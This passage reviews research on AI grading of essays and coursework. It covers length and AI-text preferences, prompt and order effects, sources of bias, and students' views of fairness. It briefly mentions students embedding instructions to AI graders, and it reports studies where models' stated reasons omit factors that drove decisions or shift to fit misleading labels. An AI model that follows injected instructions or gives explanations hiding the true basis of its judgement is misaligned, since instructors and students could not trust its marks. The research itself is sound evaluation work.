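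In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested six GPT and Llama models on 5,269 essays by American school students and learners of English. Compared with human raters, the models gave higher marks to short, underdeveloped essays and lower marks to longer essays with minor errors. This result and the finding on length can both be true, though they appear to conflict. If AI marks rise with length less steeply than human marks do, as in the table above, short essays will get higher marks from the AI than from a person.

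The evidence that the models respond to shortness or minor errors is weak, though. Mathew and colleagues read essays on which the models and human raters differed widely. Most short essays had low human marks, and compression raises low marks whatever the essay's length. Similarly, an essay with the highest possible human mark can only get the same mark or a lower one from the AI. The models' comments on the top essays did often mention small errors, which suggests that the errors mattered, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from existing collections whether human raters are more tolerant of them.

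### Correlation and experiment

A correlation between length and AI marks doesn't show that length raises the marks. Suppose one system gives four marks for every relevant point and another gives four marks for every 100 words. If students in a class need about 100 words to make a relevant point, the two systems will give nearly the same marks, and both sets of marks will rise with length, even though only the second system rewards length itself.

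An experiment can distinguish the two systems. If someone adds 300 words of padding to an essay, its mark stays the same under the first system and rises by 12 under the second. Comparing essays with the same human mark is less reliable, because errors in the human marks can create a false effect of length, just as they can create a false gap between groups.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the effect of length on AI judgments, using general AI answers rather than student work. Five models compared 50 answers with longer versions that added detail but no new facts. Three of the models, including one from the Llama family, tended to favour the longer version, while Claude slightly favoured the original. In a second test, where the longer answer was also more complete, Claude chose it 96% of the time, so it rewarded useful length without rewarding padding. An instructor therefore can't assume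 that every model favours long essays.

Experiments that pad essays also need careful interpretation, because padding makes an essay less focused. If the rubric rewards concise writing, the padded version should get a lower mark.

### Text written by AI

Language models may give higher marks to AI-written text. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the Estonian school-leaving exam and then graded them. It gave 19 of them the full 27 points, while it gave the students' essays an average of 18.2.

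This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 favours AI text, because nobody else marked the AI essays and they may have been better. GPT-4.1 also scored the students' essays higher than human graders did, who gave them about 14 on average. If human graders had given the AI essays about 23, GPT-4.1 would have inflated the AI essays' scores no more than the students'.

Human markers often rate AI text highly too. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), Graduate Record Examination raters who did not know that AI had written some of the essays gave the AI essays average scores between 4 and 5 out of 6. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that application essays improved sharply after ChatGPT appeared, on a quality measure calibrated to admissions officers' ratings. A rubric that rewards correct grammar will reward AI text whether a person or a machine applies it. ETS argues for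 reconsidering the use of features that AI can improve with little effort in automated scoring, especially for unsupervised work.

Evidence also suggests that AI evaluators favour some text for reasons other than its quality. According to *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), research shows that they give higher ratings to text whose wording is predictable to them, even when a different model wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments on AI preferences and found that models share a preference for AI text but have no detectable extra preference for their own. If this holds for student work, an instructor can't avoid the problem by grading with a different company's model from the one students use.

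There is less evidence from actual coursework. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that language models rate GPT essays above human ones. Fenollosa (2025), in *AI favors texts written by other AIs*, describes the same problem in the grading of students' project reports, but this is one lecturer's experience. Older systems could have the opposite bias. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023), feature-based engines trained on human essays scored human text considerably higher than GPT text.

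Submitted text can also contain instructions to the AI grader, a risk that *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) raises for school-leaving exams.

### The prompt and the rubric

The same essay can get a different mark when only the prompt changes. Across the 27 prompts that Corsi and colleagues tried, the typical error (root mean square) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks for Gemini, 10.5 to 11.7 for Claude and 8.8 to 9.5 for GPT. No prompt was best for all three models. For GPT, the prompts that worked well at Cambridge tended to work badly at Manchester Met, with a rank correlation of −0.61. This comparison used only 27 assignments from Cambridge, so some of the reversal may be due to chance.

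The most accurate prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric, which is a problem for fairness. Without one, a model can only grade against its own implicit standard for a good psychology essay, so a student who asks which criterion lost them marks can't get a proper answer. Including the rubric makes it possible to check the mark against stated criteria, but doesn't guarantee that the model applies them.

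A more detailed rubric helps in some cases and hurts in others. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) compared a full rubric with a simplified one on essays by learners of English. Three of four older models were about equally accurate with both, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the full rubric. Its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, also did worse with the full rubric in Corsi and colleagues' study.

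Kucia and colleagues found that the effect depends on what the model has to score. They compared prompts that gave only the names of the criteria with prompts that gave the full rubric. For the most accurate model, Llama 3.1 70B, the full text had these effects:

| | Criteria names only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark from 1 to 6: QWK | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| One overall mark from 1 to 6: AI average minus human average | −0.39 | −0.05 |
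| Six separate marks from 1 to 5: QWK | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Six separate marks from 1 to 5: AI average minus human average | −0.66 | −0.83 |

The full rubric raised the average overall mark by about a third of a point and lowered the average of the separate marks, even with the same model and essays in each comparison. Mathew and colleagues likewise found that adding two marked examples or the student's school year could change the marks while mostly keeping the essays in the same order. These changes matter most when an instructor uses fixed grade boundaries, because a whole class's marks can cross a boundary.

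### Other students' work in the same chat

An instructor can save time by pasting many answers into one prompt, but then each student's mark may depend on the other answers. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had language models grade 2,000 short answers in random batches of 25, then regrade them in reshuffled batches. One correct science answer got full credit when graded alone and in one batch, but only partial credit in two others.

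For five small, openly available models, reshuffling changed 11% to 22% of decisions in grading short answers and identifying harmful comments. Renaming the labels or rewording the instructions changed far fewer. Somewhat larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions, so the effect may be smaller still in the leading models, which the researchers did not test. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so someone checking only accuracy would miss the problem.

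Both the other answers and the marks the model gave them affect its later decisions. Xie and Alanwar found that 7% to 23% of later decisions changed when they replaced only the marks the model had already given, and 9% to 26% changed when they replaced only the text of the other answers.

The quality of one piece of work may also affect how an AI grades the next. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three models judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those just after an acceptance. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

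Up to about half of this gap could arise because each proposal appears only once per batch. After a rejection, the other 29 proposals include slightly more good ones than they do after an acceptance. If the model always made the same decision about each proposal, this alone would create a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 of the 6.4 percentage points observed.

Grading students one after another in the same chat can also change their grades. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 reports from a postgraduate software engineering course. The model graded each report in a separate request, then all of them in one chat in alphabetical order of file name, then all of them in another chat in reverse order. The grades from both chats differed significantly from those given in separate requests. Kay and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's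 average mark rose when it graded essays in one chat.

The two orders produced similar grades for the class as a whole, but individual students' grades differed. Agreement between the two rankings of the reports was only 0.53 (1 is perfect), even though each set of grades was an average of three runs. When each report was graded in a separate request, single runs agreed with each other at 0.67 or better. Separate grading also put more of the reports with low human grades in the bottom fifth, but the percentages suggest a difference of only one or two reports.

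If an AI grades files in alphabetical order in the same chat, a student's surname could affect the grade, as it did with human graders at Michigan. Starting a new chat for each student prevents this.

### A change of model

A newer model may grade the same essays differently, and not always more accurately. Mathew and colleagues tested three generations each of GPT and Llama. The table gives the average difference from the human mark, as a share of the marking scale:

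| Model | American school essays | Essays by learners of English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24% | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37% | 20% |

On the school essays, GPT improved with each generation while Llama got worse. On the learners' essays, the middle generation was the most accurate in both families. The models also differ in size and design (GPT-5 mini, for example, is a small version of GPT-5), so age is not the only possible reason for the differences.

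Corsi and colleagues warn that a provider can also update a model without notice, so an instructor could unknowingly grade half the class by one standard and half by another.

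## Why is it hard to say where a biased grade comes from?

Suppose an instructor finds that an AI system gives lower marks to students who write in a second language. The cause could be the model, the prompt, the human marks used for comparison or several other things. Some of these causes produce the same figures, and usually nobody has the evidence to tell them apart.

### Where a bias can enter

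| Possible source | Evidence that would single it out | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference marks | New marks for the same work from people who don't know the students | The university, which has the work and the markers |
| Data used to train the model | The same model trained again without the suspect texts | The model's developer |
| Fine-tuning on marked work | Marks from the model before and after fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning on different essays | Whoever fine-tuned it, such as a vendor or exam board |
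| Rubric and prompt | Marks for the same essays with one part of the prompt changed | The instructor, or the vendor if the tool hides its prompt |
| Earlier conversation | Marks for the same essays in separate chats and in different orders | The instructor |
| Conversion of marks to bands | The marks before conversion | The instructor or the university |

Evidence about the original training data is the hardest to get. Williamson points out that people who build a scoring engine from marked work can list and control everything it learns from. A vendor that builds a grading tool on someone else's language model can't list or control that model's training data. Fine-tuning is easier to study. For example, Guo and colleagues trained engines on work from different mixes of students and measured how the gap for English learners changed.

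The choice of human marker can decide whether an AI system looks harsh or generous. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Three AI models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The models look far too generous compared with the examiner who gave it 1, and too harsh compared with the one who gave it 8.

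Marked examples in a prompt can also cause errors. *SciEx* (2024), a test of older models on science exams, found that Mixtral and GPT-4V gave an answer the same mark as the example in the prompt 25% of the time, compared with 13% for Llama 3. Some matches must be coincidences, but Mixtral and GPT-4V graded worse when the example answered the same question than when it answered a different one, which suggests they were copying the example's mark. An instructor can test for this by swapping in an example with a different mark.

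Converting marks to bands can create a gap between groups even when the marks contain none. If an AI system takes the same two marks off every essay, a group whose essays deserve 60 or 61 will lose its Upper Seconds, while a group whose essays deserve 65 will keep them.

Sources can also combine. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the full rubric reduced accuracy only for Gemini, although Gemini's best prompt for a small sample of Cambridge assignments included it. Changing either the model or the rubric would have removed the extra error, so neither was the sole cause.

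### One gap, three explanations

Suppose human markers give an average of 62 both to a set of essays by first-language writers and to a set by second-language writers. An AI system marks the same essays and gives an average of 62 to the first set and 59 to the second. At least three explanations fit these figures.

**Human leniency.** The markers know their students and, out of sympathy, add three marks to the work of second-language writers. The essays deserve 59, which is the grade the AI gave.

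**AI penalty.** The essays deserve 62, but the AI takes off three marks for unidiomatic phrasing that the rubric doesn't count.

In this example class, nobody is biased, but the human marks contain error and have a reliability of 0.7. First-language writers average 62 and second-language writers average 52. Because of regression to the mean, the second-language essays that received 62 deserve 59 on average (52 + 0.7 × 10).

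The right response depends on the cause. Adding three marks to every second-language essay would correct an AI penalty. If the markers were lenient, it would restore their leniency. If the gap came from marker error, it would make the whole group's marks three too high. Further data can separate the explanations:

| Further evidence | Human leniency | AI penalty | Marker error |
|---|---|---|---|
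| AI average minus human average for all second-language writers | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Average new mark for the 62s from someone who doesn't know the students | 59 | 62 | 59 |
| Change in the AI mark when someone corrects only the phrasing | 0 | +3 | 0 |

The averages for the whole group identify marker error, and the new marks then distinguish leniency from an AI penalty. But if unidiomatic writing prompts sympathy, the new marker may also be lenient. The essays would then get 62 again, and leniency would look like an AI penalty. Correcting the phrasing would then be a better test, provided the corrections don't also make the argument clearer.

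Real figures may reflect all three causes at once. For example, the markers might add one mark while the AI takes off two. The answer also depends on whether the rubric rewards idiomatic English, and if the rubric is ambiguous, more data can't settle that.

A second AI system can't reliably settle a disagreement about a grade, because different models tend to make the same errors. The three models that Corsi and colleagues tested agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they were least accurate when measured against the human marks.

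### Looking inside the system

An expert can trace a grade gap between groups in a feature-based engine by reading its formula. Suppose the formula adds two marks for every 100 words, and second-language writers' essays are 150 words shorter on average. Length then accounts for three marks of the difference between the groups, and the designers can reduce its weight. But the formula doesn't show whether the weight is fair. The engine may have learned it because markers liked long essays, or because the longer essays made more relevant points.

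According to Williamson, it is unknown whether marks from the other kinds of system depend on relevant features. Some tools are designed to show this by highlighting the words or sentences that most affected a mark, but Williamson warns that their results can be misleading. Even an accurate highlight may not show what caused the mark, because a highlighted sentence might contain both the student's main argument and a grammar mistake, and either could have changed the mark.

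One way to test whether a highlighted sentence affected a score is to delete it and score the text again. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Scoring to Explanations*, using transcripts of mathematics lessons that AI systems scored from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. For fine-tuned models such as BERT, they used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each sentence raises or lowers the score. They asked prompted language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, to list the ten most influential sentences.

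Deleting the sentences that SHAP identified usually changed the scores more, and more consistently, than deleting the ones the language models named as important. The models named these sentences in a separate request from the one that produced the score, so they were judging which sentences looked important, with no record of how the score arose. The systems in the study scored teachers' feedback rather than students' work, but the task was similar because they applied a rubric to a long text.

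Researchers can examine openly available models more closely because they can read and alter the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, did this with 25 models and a Taiwanese test of English writing. They started with 26 good answers and used another model to make versions that were worse on one criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary. For each criterion, they calculated the average difference between the internal numbers for the good and worse versions, which they called a "direction". They then added these directions to the internal numbers while the models scored an answer.

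When an answer had one criterion damaged, such as grammar, adding the matching direction raised its score by only 0.007 points more than adding a mismatched one, less than 2% of the effect. If the model judged grammar separately, the grammar direction should have helped an answer with damaged grammar much more than the vocabulary direction. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect, whichever criterion was damaged. A low grammar score from such a model may therefore mostly reflect a general impression of the writing.

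Human raters also let a general impression affect their marks for separate criteria, which researchers call a halo effect. Huang and colleagues had no human marks for the separate criteria, so they could not tell whether the models were reproducing this effect. The models were also small and lacked the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and most agreed only weakly with human raters. The seven that agreed most closely showed the same pattern, but leading models might not. Outside researchers can't run this experiment on most commercial models, because the companies don't release the models themselves.

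### The reasons a model gives

When an instructor asks a language model to explain a mark it has already given, the explanation can't have influenced the mark, because the model produces its text in order. Some researchers train models on reasons written after the mark was set. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) gives a model an essay and its correct level for a critical-thinking skill, from 0 to 4, and asks it to justify that level. The scoring model then learns to produce both a level and a justification. This may teach it to write convincing reasons, but the reasons it learns from are not a record of how anyone chose the level.

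The reasons a model gives before the mark can influence it, but they may still leave out something important. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. The researchers changed one attribute of an application at a time, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model gave that attribute as a reason.

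In one example, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, but religion wasn't among the reasons the model gave. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version of the application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points.

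The factors missing from models' explanations also included English proficiency and the formality of the writing, both of which could matter in grading. But when one model's explanation left out a factor, the others' often included it, so stated reasons are sometimes informative. They can also be selective. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

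In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had AI judges compare pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older kind of software. When the researchers put misleading labels on the summaries without changing the texts, the judges' choices and explanations shifted to fit the labels. The effect was smaller when the judges had to write down evidence for each criterion before scoring and could not revise it afterwards.

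*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave reasons for essay scores that were close in meaning to human raters' reasons, and it presents this as support for automated scoring. But the similarity only shows that the reasons are plausible. A model could write the same comment about weak evidence whether it lowered the mark for the evidence or for the student's phrasing.

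A University of Georgia study of shortcuts in AI grading also relies on what a model wrote about grading. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral, an openly available model from 2023, to write rules for grading 12 middle-school science questions, then compared them with experts' rules. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Mixtral scored 0.66 when its prompt included experts' rules for the other questions, but 0.35 when it also included graded student answers.

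When given graded answers, Mixtral tended to write rules that just listed keywords. One question asked students to explain how heating water changes the movement of its molecules. One of Mixtral's rules required only that the student's model show "the water molecules before and after heating", which a student could do without knowing that heat makes the molecules move faster. Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, gives a similar example in the University of Georgia's account of the study. If a student mentions a rise in temperature, the LLM may grade the answer as if the student knows that the particles speed up.

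Mixtral graded 48% of answers correctly with the rules it wrote after seeing graded answers, and 49% with rules that matched the experts' much better. Wu and colleagues note that students who use the right keywords have probably also reasoned correctly, so a system that relies on keywords can be as accurate as one that follows the argument. The study did not test answers with the right keywords and the wrong reasoning, which would distinguish the two systems.

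Mixtral also graded poorly. It was right about 34% of the time without detailed rules and about 50% of the time with the experts' rules. The test used equal numbers of answers at each level, so guessing would be right a third of the time on three-level questions and half the time on two-level questions. Mixtral did no better than chance without detailed rules, so its shortcuts may not be typical of current models.

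### Can people explain their marks any better?

Defenders of AI grading can reply that human markers are black boxes too. Christodoulou and Wheadon discuss this possibility in *The black box of AI assessment*. They work for No More Marking, which sells AI assessment to schools. The company's AI judges compare two pieces of children's writing and choose the better one. They agree with human judges 82% to 83% of the time, while two human judges agree about 85% of the time. Christodoulou read the largest disagreements between the AI and human judges and found that in most of them a person had pressed the wrong button or misjudged the work because of bad handwriting.

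The company has a commercial interest in these results, and the results don't show which features of the writing its AI judges respond to. An overall agreement of 82.5% could mean 85% agreement on nine-tenths of the comparisons and 60% on the rest, which might involve one group of children. The company also reports that its AI judges' scores rise with children's age, as earlier research would predict. But older children usually write more, so a judge that only counted words might produce a similar pattern. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves warn that an AI could be perfectly consistent while measuring only length.

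Human graders can't fully explain their marks, and Corsi and colleagues cite research showing that even experienced assessors in the same department interpret the same criteria differently. But even incomplete reasons can be useful. In the Thai bar exam, one examiner gave an answer a mark of 1 and wrote that the candidate had left out the decisive section of the law. Another gave it a 7 and thought the section was implicit. A third person can read the answer, see where the examiners disagree and decide whether the candidate needed to name the section.

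An AI's reasons can be useful in the same way. When GPT-5.4 Pro gave the answer 5.5, it also commented on the missing section. Anyone can check that comment against the answer, whether or not the omission lowered the mark. That may be enough for a student contesting a grade, since the question is whether the work deserves the mark. But someone tracing a bias also needs to know what changed the mark.

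AI systems are easier to test than people in one respect. A researcher can submit the same essay a hundred times in separate chats, with small changes each time, and the model will have no memory of the earlier versions, whereas a human marker would soon recognise the essay.

### Finding a bias without knowing its cause

Tests like these can reveal a bias from inputs and outputs alone. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* found that two models penalised informal essays, but it did not show whether they had learned to do so from books, websites or later training. An instructor who finds such a penalty has good reason to stop using the system for essays, whatever the cause. Fixing the system is harder, because a developer needs to know which part to change.

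Comparing a model's inputs and outputs can help locate the source of a bias but may not explain it. Kay and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave higher marks on average when it marked 50 essays in one chat than when it marked each essay in a separate chat. The difference was 5.9 marks for GPT-4o and 10.9 for GPT-5.1. The rubric and essays were the same, so the earlier conversation is the likely source. The researchers found "no clear explanation" and speculate that the model was recalibrating itself as it marked. They used the same order of essays throughout and did not analyse whether an essay's position affected its mark.

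The study's published figures suggest that GPT-5.1's marks more likely jumped within the first few essays and then stayed high than climbed steadily. The first essay in the chat had no earlier conversation to affect it, so if the marks had climbed steadily from there, an average rise of 10.9 would mean that the last essay gained about 22 marks. That climb alone would give the marks a standard deviation of more than 6. But GPT-5.1's marks were the least spread out in the study, with a standard deviation 4.5 marks below that of the human marks. The standard error reported for the human average implies a human standard deviation of about 6.4, which leaves only about 2 for GPT-5.1.

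The researchers could check whether the marks jumped early in the chat by plotting them in the order ChatGPT gave them, then repeating the test with the essays shuffled. If they did, only the first few students would be at a disadvantage within the class, but the class as a whole would get higher marks than one whose instructor used a separate chat for each essay. Neither check would explain why a chat full of marked essays leads ChatGPT to give higher marks.

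## Do students and instructors regard AI grading as fair?

Students can rarely test their grades for bias, so they judge AI grading by what they can see, usually the mark, the comments and what the instructor says about the process. Researchers who study these judgements distinguish procedural fairness (how the marker reached the mark) from distributive fairness (whether the work deserved it).

Students can judge the fairness of a grading procedure differently from the fairness of the grade. A student may accept that the marker followed the rubric and still think the essay deserved more than a 58, or be happy with a 68 but object that nobody read the essay. Student Voice AI's *Why assessment fairness does not feel the same to every student* describes an experiment by Powell, Kambouri and Rentzelas in which 214 business students in the United States and South Korea sorted cards and received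 feedback that the researchers had manipulated. The students distinguished the fairness of the procedure from the fairness of their result. But *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fair process effect", in which people accept a bad result more readily if they think the procedure was fair.

### Distrust of AI as the only marker

Gerard, Macleod and colleagues surveyed students and staff at Ulster University every February from 2024 to 2026 (*From Novelty to Normalisation*, 2026). Nearly half strongly disagreed that they trusted AI to mark assignments, and only about 10% agreed. Trust did not change significantly over the three surveys, although both students and staff reported more experience with AI tools by the end.

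The wording may have affected the students' answers. Their version of the statement was about trusting AI "instead of my instructor", so a student who would welcome AI as a second marker had good reason to disagree. But teaching staff also tended to disagree, even though their version didn't mention replacing anyone.

In *Human Oversight and Acceptance of AI-Assisted Assessment Among University Students*, Daronkola, Sadeghi and colleagues tested whether having a human marker matters to students. They had 340 students choose repeatedly between descriptions of marking systems that varied in who did the marking (a person, an AI system or both), whether the marking recognised creativity, how reliable it was, how it combined feedback and how quickly results came back. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

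The type of marker mattered most. *AI-assisted marking in higher education*, an earlier summary of the experiment from the University of Melbourne, reports that students consistently preferred marking by a person and an AI system together and strongly rejected marking by AI alone. Students taking a course to develop themselves cared more about rich feedback and creativity, while those meeting a requirement cared more about speed.

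The students were choosing between descriptions, so they could not check whether a system described as reliable really was. A preference for hybrid marking also leaves open how much the person should do. Hybrid marking can mean that a lecturer marks every essay and uses AI to catch mistakes, or that the lecturer only glances at the AI's marks before releasing them.

### Teacher or AI?

Experiments that ask students to compare a teacher with an AI system have produced opposite results. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* (Chai, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 172 Chinese undergraduates read about a speaking test, a mark for work during the term and a final paper, and rated how fair a teacher and an AI system would be in each case, from 1 to 7. They rated the AI system higher in all three cases, by 0.3 points for the speaking test and the final paper and by 0.6 for the term mark.

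In a second study, 149 students also rated an imagined AI system as more transparent than the teacher, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the AI's higher fairness rating. But nobody can trace how a real language model arrives at a mark, so real AI grading may lack the transparency that made the imagined system seem fair.

Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, found the opposite among 250 Chinese seventh-graders. The pupils imagined getting 6 out of 10 for mathematics homework from either their regular teacher or an AI system. They rated the fairness of the teacher's grading at 3.58 on a five-point scale and the AI's at 2.99.

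Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the marker explained the mark, as Chai and colleagues did in a third study with 145 students. These are the average fairness ratings:

| Situation | AI, no explanation | AI, explanation | Teacher, no explanation | Teacher, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai: speaking test (1–7) | 4.40 | 6.03 | 3.63 | 5.70 |
| Chai: term mark (1–7) | 4.43 | 5.96 | 3.79 | 5.75 |
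| Chai: final paper (1–7) | 4.50 | 5.90 | 3.97 | 5.87 |
| Zhang: homework (1–5) | 2.86 | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.99 |

For the undergraduates, an explanation mattered far more than who did the marking. It raised the ratings by 1.4 to 2.1 points and narrowed the gap between teacher and AI. Chai and colleagues report that no significant gap remained, but their *t* value of 2.42 for the speaking test would normally be significant in a sample of this size, so either the value or the conclusion must be wrong. For the seventh-graders, an explanation raised ratings of the teacher much more than ratings of the AI, so the gap widened from 0.31 to 0.88.

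Some of this contradiction may come from how the explanations were presented. The undergraduates in Chai's study read only that the marker had provided a note explaining the grade, so they could imagine a satisfying one. The pupils in Zhang's study read the actual note, which gave skipped steps as the reason for taking off four points out of ten. The pupils were also thinking of a teacher they knew, while the undergraduates were thinking of teachers in general.

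The two studies also measured different kinds of fairness. Chai's scenarios didn't mention a particular grade, so students could judge only the procedure. Zhang's fairness score combined a question about whether the evaluation was fair with one about whether the mark was reasonable, so it mixes procedural and distributive fairness.

Zhang's result is weaker than a sample of 250 suggests, because the researchers randomised only four whole classes, one for each column of the table. If the class that read the teacher's explanation happened to have a popular mathematics teacher, that alone could have widened the gap.

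### Good grades and bad grades

Students may also favour whichever marker they expect to treat them better. In an experiment with 228 South Korean college students, Jones-Jang, Chung and colleagues (*Fairness perceptions of AI in grading systems*, 2025) found that students generally preferred professors to AI graders. Students who were dissatisfied with the current grading system were more open to AI, especially when they received low grades. Students who received high grades preferred professors no matter how dissatisfied they were.

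Some support for AI grading may therefore reflect opposition to the current grading. Support could also depend on how generously the AI grades. ChatGPT gave higher average marks than the human marker in most of Kay and colleagues' tests, and students might call such a system fair because it raised their grades.

Esch and colleagues studied the effect of a good result using real decisions about course topics rather than grades. They told 329 students at a German university that either the lecturer or an AI system had allocated their presentation topics, though the process was the same in both cases. Students' views of its fairness didn't depend on who they thought had made the decision, or on whether the researchers had told them the process was fair. Students who were happier with their topic rated the process as fairer, but this is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't control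 how happy students were with their topics. An unwanted presentation topic also matters less than losing a First, so students might care more about who decides their grades.

### What students know about the marker

In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling students how well an AI grader performs makes them more willing to accept it. Students in an introductory programming course in the United States explained in plain English what a piece of code did, and a grader built on GPT-4 marked their answers right or wrong and suggested improvements. The researchers told 81 students how accurate the grader had been on earlier students' answers and that it did not look for keywords. Another 74 students knew only that an AI was grading them.

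On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 and the others at 0.59 (*p* = 0.03). But the informed students were no more willing to have it grade their exams, averaging 0.78 compared with 0.84 for the others. The difference in perceived accuracy may be due to chance, because the researchers compared the groups on nine questions. If the information had no effect and the questions were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant result.

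Both groups were fairly willing to let AI grade their exams, unlike the Ulster students. They had just used the grader on short answers with a clear standard of correctness, and they were used to course staff checking automated exam grades. The Ulster students were judging AI marking of all their assignments in place of marking by instructors. Students may therefore accept AI grading of a short answer that they can appeal but reject it for an essay.

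Students' opinions also vary with whether they think the marker is human. Thomas, Yildirim-Erbasli and Hariharan (2026), in *Exploring Undergraduate Students' Perceptions of AI vs. Human Scoring and Feedback*, showed 159 Canadian undergraduates writing samples with scores and comments from either a person or ChatGPT. Students often guessed the source wrongly. Those who mistook AI grading for human grading had more favourable views, and those who mistook human grading for AI grading had less favourable ones. The AI label may lower opinions, but students may also have guessed "human" because they liked the comments. Confidence in AI scoring also fell after exposure to AI grading, which is stronger evidence that the label has an effect.

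### Students who saw AI grades for their own work

Few studies cover students' views of AI grades on their own work, and the samples are small. In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) gave 27 computer science students a ChatGPT assessment of their final project after a teaching assistant had graded it. The students rated the fairness of the AI's grading at 4.2 out of 5 when they judged it alone. When they compared the two, 60% found the teaching assistant fairer, although the AI gave higher grades, and 57% found the AI's feedback clearer. Some students evidently thought the teaching assistant was fairer even though they found the AI's feedback clearer.

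The higher grades may have influenced the students less because the teaching assistant had already graded the project and the AI's assessment was only for research. The 60% is also only about 16 of 27 students. Even if the 27 were a random sample of all such students, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, so the study can't show that most students would find a teaching assistant fairer.

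In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), AI-assisted grades counted towards a programming course with about 24 students. Nobody asked for a regrade, and the seven students who answered a survey gave the grading average ratings of 4.0 to 4.2 out of 5 on questions about fairness, trust and clarity. If the other 17 or so had given an average rating of 2.5, the class average would have been about 3, which is neutral. The lack of regrade requests is also hard to interpret, since students may have been satisfied or may not have checked their grades.

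Bello (2026), in *Clusters of student perceptions of AI-assisted grading*, surveyed 142 marketing students and sorted them into Enthusiasts, Pragmatists and Skeptics. The groups differed in how fair they considered AI grading and how involved they expected the instructor to be. The survey is better evidence that marketing students disagree than of how many hold each view. The statistical method can divide a sample into groups even when opinions vary smoothly from one extreme to the other. The sample is also small. A percentage from 142 randomly chosen students has a margin of error of about 8 points, and one from a third of them has a margin of about 14.

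### Marking as an obligation to students

Instructors are divided too. Among the 491 faculty members in UBC's survey, some used generative AI to ease heavy workloads and others saw it as a threat to the university's core mission. In Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* (2026), 68% of faculty said their school had not adequately prepared them to use generative AI for teaching or mentoring. Both surveys covered AI in teaching generally.

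The case for AI marking often starts with workload. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, is interested in whether AI can reduce the work of marking and giving feedback. In Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’*, Moule, who speaks for Jisc's trial, adds that students consistently complain that marking and feedback are inconsistent, slow or brief. If instructors owe students prompt and consistent marks, AI might help them provide those marks.

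Others argue that instructors owe students their own attention and judgement. Hall (2026) interviewed American academics for *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation*, a Chronicle of Higher Education report funded by Watermark, which sells assessment software. One of them, the historian Cameron Blevins, had an AI tool grade three old essays in 2024, and its grades mostly matched his. He still hasn't adopted it, because he considers accuracy "only one piece of the puzzle". Kevin Gannon, also a historian, says that instructors who hand over marking lose track of how their students are progressing. He calls it "a bait and switch" for colleges to advertise personal relationships with teachers and then let software do the grading.

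Panagiotis Ipeirotis, who teaches at New York University's business school, disagrees. He had three language models grade the oral exams of 36 students and concluded that the models were stricter than the human graders but more consistent and fairer. His opinion is informed, but it isn't an independent test, because he built the system and was one of the two human graders.

OpRaise gives the fullest account of marking as an obligation to students. Alongside its tests of AI marking, it held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Participants described a "social contract" in which students work hard and academics engage with what they have written. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One Manchester Metropolitan student worried that a hard-working student who got terrible AI feedback might feel that nobody important had received the work.

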